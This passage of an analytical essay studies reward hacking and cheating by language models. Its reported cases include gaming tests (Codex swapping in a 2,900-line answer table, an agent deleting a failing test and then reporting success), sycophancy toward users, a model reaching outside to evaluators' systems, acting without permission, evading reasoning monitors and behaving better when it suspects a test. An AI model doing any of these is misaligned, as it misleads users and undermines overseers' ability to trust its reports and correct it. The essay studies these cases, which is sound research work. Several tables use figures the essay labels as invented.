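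However, most of the gap was not cheating in the ordinary sense. One agent built a database that passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that join, group and filter tables did not work together. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found few deliberate exploits. An honest but weak programmer would have the same kind of gap. The trend mainly shows that stronger models write better software, and is weak evidence that they cheat less.

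The most blatant exploit in SpecBench came from a strong agent, OpenAI's Codex, which was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The procedure that managed the run kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so the table replaced the compiler. Codex's final score of zero on the hidden tests therefore greatly understates its ability.

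### Why ability can push the rate either way

These results conflict less than they seem to. In a simplified picture, a model cheats when it gets stuck, finds an exploit and is willing to use it. Greater ability makes a model less likely to get stuck but more likely to find an exploit. Its willingness depends largely on how its developer trained it. The table shows invented probabilities for these three conditions, multiplied together, for four models, first on ordinary tasks and then on impossible ones, where every model gets stuck.

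| Model | Gets stuck | Finds an exploit | Uses it | Cheating rate, ordinary tasks | Cheating rate, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Strong, trained not to cheat | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.45% | 4.5% |

On ordinary tasks, the moderately capable model cheats most, and the strong model seems to cheat about as often as the weak one. On impossible tasks, cheating rises steeply with ability unless the developer has trained against it. This is consistent with ImpossibleBench, which found that cheating rose with ability except in one developer's models.

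Difficulty has a similar effect in real tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) found that cheating was widespread but took different forms in different models. According to Rogero, one of its main findings is that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw something similar in its tests in February and March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. AISI's most extreme case came from a test that its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

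Training also affects models' willingness to cheat. Zhao and colleagues cite another result from Thaman's benchmark, in which reinforcement learning after pretraining raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. This is consistent with the growth in reward-seeking during the o3 training run described earlier. But reinforcement learning also raises ability, so comparing models with more and less of it cannot separate willingness from ability.

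This account leaves out cheating for convenience. A model that could work out an answer may still look it up because that is quicker, and greater ability would not reduce that kind of cheating.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not say how capable it was, because the model cheated so often. METR measures ability as a *time horizon*. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, skilled people do the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes them. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which can be written as

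p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. A model with a horizon of 8 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person a full working day, however quickly the model itself works.

To fit the curve, METR has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and a cheated attempt doesn't clearly belong in either group. Here are invented results for a model that makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

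| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheated attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The fitted horizon is about 7 hours if cheated attempts count as failures and about 25 hours if the evaluator discards them. If they count as successes, the model passes 80% of even the longest tasks, and the fitted success rate doesn't fall to one half until tasks take hundreds of thousands of hours. That figure is meaningless, since the longest task takes 64 hours.

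GPT-5.6 Sol's results followed the same pattern. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheated attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

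Cheating inflates a score when the evaluator misses or accepts it. But it also hides ability, because a cheated attempt provides no evidence of what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting every cheat as a failure amounts to assuming that the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly. If it could have done half of them, the figure of 11.3 hours is too low. But any cheats that went undetected counted as successes and pushed it too high.

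Discarding the cheated attempts is a neutral compromise only if the model cheats regardless of how an attempt is going. If it cheats mainly when stuck, the remaining attempts are disproportionately ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's recoverable ability would require closing the exploits and rerunning the tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

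METR also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Yet even on the least favorable count, the model could do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. This suggests that a model can cheat heavily and still be highly capable. It doesn't show that cheating helped the model become capable, and a version trained on better rewards might have been even more capable.

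METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught worse behavior. If future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Lower rates in the newest models

By the end of 2026, the strongest models were cheating much less on some tests. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Its definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared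 system deleted a large file another team was still using.

The table combines the tracker's rates with rates for four other models from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
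| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least, of the 20 tested, were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are also among the strongest public models, so on this test high ability goes with little cheating. The self-limiting view predicts this, but the developers' efforts to stop cheating are a simpler explanation. OpenAI reports that it changed GPT-6 Astra's training at several stages, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

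Meanwhile, ability kept rising. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, by November 2026. Cheating rates have changed less steadily. In June, OpenAI's models had the highest rate METR had detected on its test, but by December they had the lowest on Gray Swan's. The two tests are too different to compare their numbers directly, but together the results make it unlikely that ability and cheating have to rise together.

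The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the November pace. METR's decision about how to count cheating therefore changes the estimate by as much as more than a year of improvement in the models would.

### When a model suspects a test

Claude Fable 5.2 also did unusually well on a *honeypot* benchmark, which is designed to tempt agents to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs, and almost never in most environments. Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate, cheated in about 30%.

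The low rate may partly reflect skill at recognizing tests. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will underestimate how much it cheats elsewhere. Suppose it cheats on 34% of tasks it believes are real and 7% of tasks it believes are tests, and it recognizes four out of five evaluations as tests. Its measured cheating rate will be about 12%, little more than a third of its rate on real work. A developer who saw only the measured rate might think the problem was nearly solved.

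Other results for Fable 5.2 suggest the same thing. It cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a honeypot. peralice concluded that it overstates its results and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The two models also had the same rate on Gray Swan's test, although their rates on the honeypot benchmark differed by a factor of three. But the honeypot findings come from a couple of days' work, and their author calls them very tentative and withdrew an earlier title that described the model as paranoid.

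Anthropic's investigators have looked for this kind of awareness by examining a model's internal activity during a behavioral audit. A judge then scores how strongly the model's recognition of a test influenced what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to connect that recognition to a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the recognition made behavior better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can adjust the measured cheating rates for the effect of test recognition.

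### Prompts, teammates and detection

Changing the wording of a prompt can affect a cheating rate as much as changing the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode in which 22 models each attempted 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

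The models responded differently to the prompts. Eight still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four cheated more when a prompt told them not to. A ranking of models by cheating rate can therefore depend on which prompt the evaluator chose.

Instructions had much less effect in an earlier test, which Rogero reproduces from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The models disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it, so they understood what people wanted. Their cheating was therefore not simply the failure of comprehension that one might expect from a model whose abilities had decayed.

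Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When agents then moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of those that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The gap between 33% and 94% is larger than the gap between most pairs of models in Gray Swan's table, though the models' abilities were the same throughout.

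Measured rates also depend on how closely evaluators check. Earlier audits of hacking challenges found cheating in 0.3% of one set of records and 3.4% of the successful attempts in another, while Kouremetis reports it in 37.1% of successful attempts under the ordinary prompt. The audits covered different models and counted different things, but part of the increase probably comes from examining all 1,518 attempts individually. AISI treats its own rates as minimums because its monitor misses some cases. Asking the models is unreliable because they did not consistently admit to cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

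Imperfect detection could easily distort a comparison of cheating rates between weaker and stronger models. If a weak and a strong model both cheat in 20% of runs, but a monitor catches 90% of the weak model's cheats and half of the strong one's, their measured rates will be 18% and 10%, and the strong model will look more honest only because the monitor misses more of its cheating.

Definitions can also distort a comparison in the other direction, by counting memorization as cheating. Endor Labs, a software security company, confirmed cheating by Claude Fable 5 on 38 of 200 coding tasks, the most it had recorded since it tightened its prompts. In nearly all of these cases, the model reproduced a fix it had memorized from its training data. Under this definition, a model that memorizes more will be counted as cheating more, even if it never tries to evade a rule. The model also solved four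 tasks that no earlier combination of model and agent software had solved, apparently without relying on memory.

Most of these tests also give models unusually many chances to cheat. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misrepresentation of success and serious evasion of monitoring in about 2% each. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests. Finally, companies can withhold a model that cheats too much, so the released models are not a random sample of what training produces.

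### How often and how elaborately

A model's ability affects how elaborately it can cheat more directly than how often it cheats, which depends heavily on its training and circumstances. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether stronger models cheat more often, but much more consistent evidence that their exploits are more sophisticated. Several sources in that review describe exploits with more steps than before, and models that reason explicitly about how the grading works. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the cheating episodes included a written rationale, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

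One of the cases Rogero describes shows how much skill an exploit can take. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering research questions with internet access, sometimes worked out which benchmark the questions came from. It then tried to find and decode the answers, and succeeded in 2 runs out of 18. The 2016 boat agent found its lagoon by trial and error over many games, whereas Opus 4.6 had to infer why it was being asked the question and plan a search based on that.

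Sophistication can also make cheating harder to recognize. When peralice first skimmed the runs in which Fable 5.2 had supposedly cheated, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. Looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which hid what its solutions did.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to exploit rewards leaves a model incompetent, because a model that could no longer plan, read code or search for information could not carry out such exploits. But the evidence consists mostly of striking examples, and there is no agreed way to measure how sophisticated an exploit is. Researchers are also more likely to publish an ingenious exploit than a dull one. And capable models still use simple tricks. In Dreadnode's study, many models just searched the internet for published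 solutions.

The risk from cheating can grow even when models cheat less often. AISI argues that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. Suppose one model cheats in 20% of its tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of those cases, while a stronger model cheats in 4% of its tasks and the reviewer catches half. The weaker model then cheats undetected in 1% of its tasks, and the stronger model in 2%.

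## Flawed rewards in released products: what was lost and what stopped them

Cheating rates don't show which reward was at fault, but OpenAI has twice explained how flawed rewards changed a released model. Both explanations came after users complained about ChatGPT. In a third case, OpenAI dropped a model before release. Outsiders know what that model did wrong, but not which reward, if any, caused it.

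### An update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

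OpenAI trains these models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

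A small change in how rewards are weighted can make training start to reinforce flattery, even if the main reward still ranks a candid answer higher. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total, 0.71 to 0.69, if user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68 if they make up 40%.

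Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline, without users, on mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned in training to win approval by flattery would therefore win it in the trial too. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively.

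OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update contains no sign of a decline in general competence, but it is weak evidence because the company published no scores. The update did make the model worse at its intended task of helping people. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect what happens when the user acts on it.

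OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI didn't report how well the new instructions worked. If they worked well, the model could still give candid answers when told to, so the loss was at least partly recoverable.

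### A reward for goblins

The second flaw lasted much longer and did much less harm. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to include it in their investigation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after the pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4.

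One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often on average as other responses. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal, which was meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets researchers examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problems that didn't.

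The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI believes the habit spread partly because some answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training made the habit stronger.

That loop also made the habit hard to stop. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice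 in the prompt and also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI mentions no loss of ability, and a loss would be surprising. If training raises the share of responses that mention goblins from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and changes nothing else, the KL divergence from the earlier model is only about 0.04. Going by the earlier experiments on forgetting, a change that small should cause almost no loss. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling test score and can be traced to a specific change.

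### A stronger model that stayed on the shelf

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, describes the model as more capable than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing hard tasks from start to finish without human help. Little else is publicly known about its abilities. OpenAI's description of Astra as "state-of-the-art" in software engineering, science and other fields, quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, refers to the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

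Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The model had therefore become more skilled and less honest, as the growing-together view predicts. But the case is weak evidence about rewards, because Jain described what the tests found and the public doesn't know what caused it. Training that rewarded finished tasks and didn't penalize false reports could produce both faults. So could a change in the mix of safety training, or greater ability that let the model act more on an existing tendency. Without a control, the effect of any flawed reward on the model's skill is also unknown.

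### Work that is hard to check

OpenAI could catch this deception because it had tests for it. Many kinds of work have no comparable test, and some experienced users think the damage from flawed rewards is concentrated in that work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, is the most detailed account of this view. Its author had mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult projects that the models did unsupervised.

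The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished. In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without checking any new code. It described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. In another, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, and the model reported only that the job was done. On conceptual and writing tasks, which no program can grade, the author found that models often barely seemed to try.

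The author attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, which rewarded work that looked complete. A grader that can't tell whether a difficult step was done well may give more credit to a confident report that skips the step than to an honest attempt with a visible failure. The author calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking and thinks it comes from a jumble of learned habits rather than a deliberate plan to deceive.

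Much of the missing performance on the coding projects was recoverable. When the author asked the model whether it had carried out the instructions in full, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. A checklist, a separate AI reviewer and a rule that stopped the model from quitting too soon mostly solved this problem, though they made the work slower and more bloated. The cause is harder to identify in conceptual work. A shallow essay may result from low effort or low ability, and asking the model for a thorough one won't reliably show which.

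This is one person's testimony. The author acknowledges that the projects were unusually hard and unlike most people's use of the models, and that some of the failures may have been honest mistakes. Many people at AI companies disagree with the essay's conclusion. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned model by a significant margin on nearly every dimension it could measure. The author replies that companies improve what they measure, and that a fixed set of tests misses misbehavior that mostly appears near the limit of a model's abilities. The essay also relays reports that Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks.

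The available measurements are consistent with the testimony but don't confirm it. The audit of 8,600 real coding sessions described earlier found serious overselling in about 2% of them, whereas the Redwood author saw cheating well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task. Both figures could be right because they cover very different work. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden tests is also consistent with the testimony, though it may only reflect weak programming. A direct test would use equally hard tasks, only half of which a program can grade, and have experts score all the results without knowing which half they came from.

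The essay's author also thought there was about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. But the author expected similar behavior to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. The low cheating rates of the newest models in December 2026 are consistent with the predicted improvement, but they are little evidence about the tasks where experts disagree.

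### How testing selects the flaws that survive

These cases suggest why released models with flawed rewards so often seem capable. If a reward ruins a model's mathematics or coding, it lowers scores that every developer watches, so the developer repairs the model or abandons it. Those scores don't reveal the problem when a reward only makes the model flattering, evasive or prone to mentioning goblins. The public therefore sees mostly this second kind of flaw.

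The table gives invented figures for 100 models trained on flawed rewards. Half lose general ability, and the other half keep it but behave worse. Developers catch most of the models that lose ability but few of those that only behave worse.

| Effect of the flawed reward | Models trained | Caught before release | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability falls | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Ability stays intact, behavior worsens | 50 | 10 | 40 |

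Of the 45 released models, 40 have kept their ability. An outsider who examined them all would conclude that a flawed reward leaves ability intact 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. If developers then add behavior tests that catch 40 of the 50 models that kept their ability, instead of 10, the outsider's figure drops to 67%, even though training hasn't changed. The outsider's figure therefore depends as much on what developers test for as on what flawed rewards do.

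So a highly capable model that cheats, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, proves that high capability and cheating can occur together, but it doesn't show how often a flawed reward leaves a model's abilities intact. The bias doesn't support the self-limiting view either, because if abandoned models are missing from the record, nobody outside the companies knows whether there were many or hardly any.

The GPT-4o update is the best evidence for this argument, because it passed OpenAI's tests but failed on a quality that none of them measured. The goblins got through several releases the same way, and ordinary task scores also failed to reveal some of the exploits in the four games with loopholes. There is less public evidence for the other half of the argument, that developers catch damage to ability early. OpenAI's remark about bugs that show up as falling scores supports it, but companies have little reason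 to publish their failed training runs, and most of the collapses described earlier come from research on small models.

GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the simple form of the argument. By Zeff's account, it was more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI stopped it because of its behavior. By then, the company had changed its procedures. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials looked good. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before the company would use it even internally. Once a company tests for a flaw, it can stop a model that has it, even if the flaw doesn't lower the model's ability scores.

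Measuring one kind of misbehavior can shift the problem to another, though. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the model, notes that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore interprets unchanged scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

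A company that picks the best-scoring of several candidate models is doing a small version of best-of-n sampling, with its own release tests as the proxy. Redwood Research makes a related argument that developers keep the training methods that produce good behavior in use, which favors honest models but also models that exploit their rewards in training and don't show it afterwards. This selection is slower and weaker than reinforcement learning because a company compares a handful of candidates rather than millions of answers, but it still favors the wrong models wherever the tests have a gap.

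The argument's division between flaws that damage ability and flaws that don't is also hard to draw, because ordinary scores cover only abilities that are easy to grade. If training has taught models to put little effort into conceptual work, and prompting can't easily change that, then they have lost something most people would call ability, but their mathematics and coding scores wouldn't reflect it. Some of the 40 apparently intact models in the table might belong in the row above.

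### Why a developer's veto is a different kind of limit

In all three cases, people stopped the flawed model or habit. If training on a flawed reward limited itself, the damage it caused would be enough to stop the model or habit. A model that answers 1 to every mathematics problem is useless whether or not anyone has a test for it, and a company loses nothing by discarding it. Such a model becomes less tempting to sell as it exploits its reward more thoroughly.

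A developer can stop a flawed model only if someone notices the flaw and the company is willing to act. Some testers noticed the problem with GPT-4o before release, but the company overruled them. It reversed that decision within days, partly because the previous version was still available. The goblins lasted for months because no one had much reason to look for them. A company can also have a financial reason not to act. GPT-6.1 Astra was valuable because it could finish hard tasks alone, so shelving it meant giving up a model customers would have paid for. A company under more competitive pressure might not have shelved it.

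Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Blocking a model's release doesn't make it less skilled or correct whatever made it deceptive. OpenAI said it would turn to improving the safety of its future models, which it expects to be even more capable.
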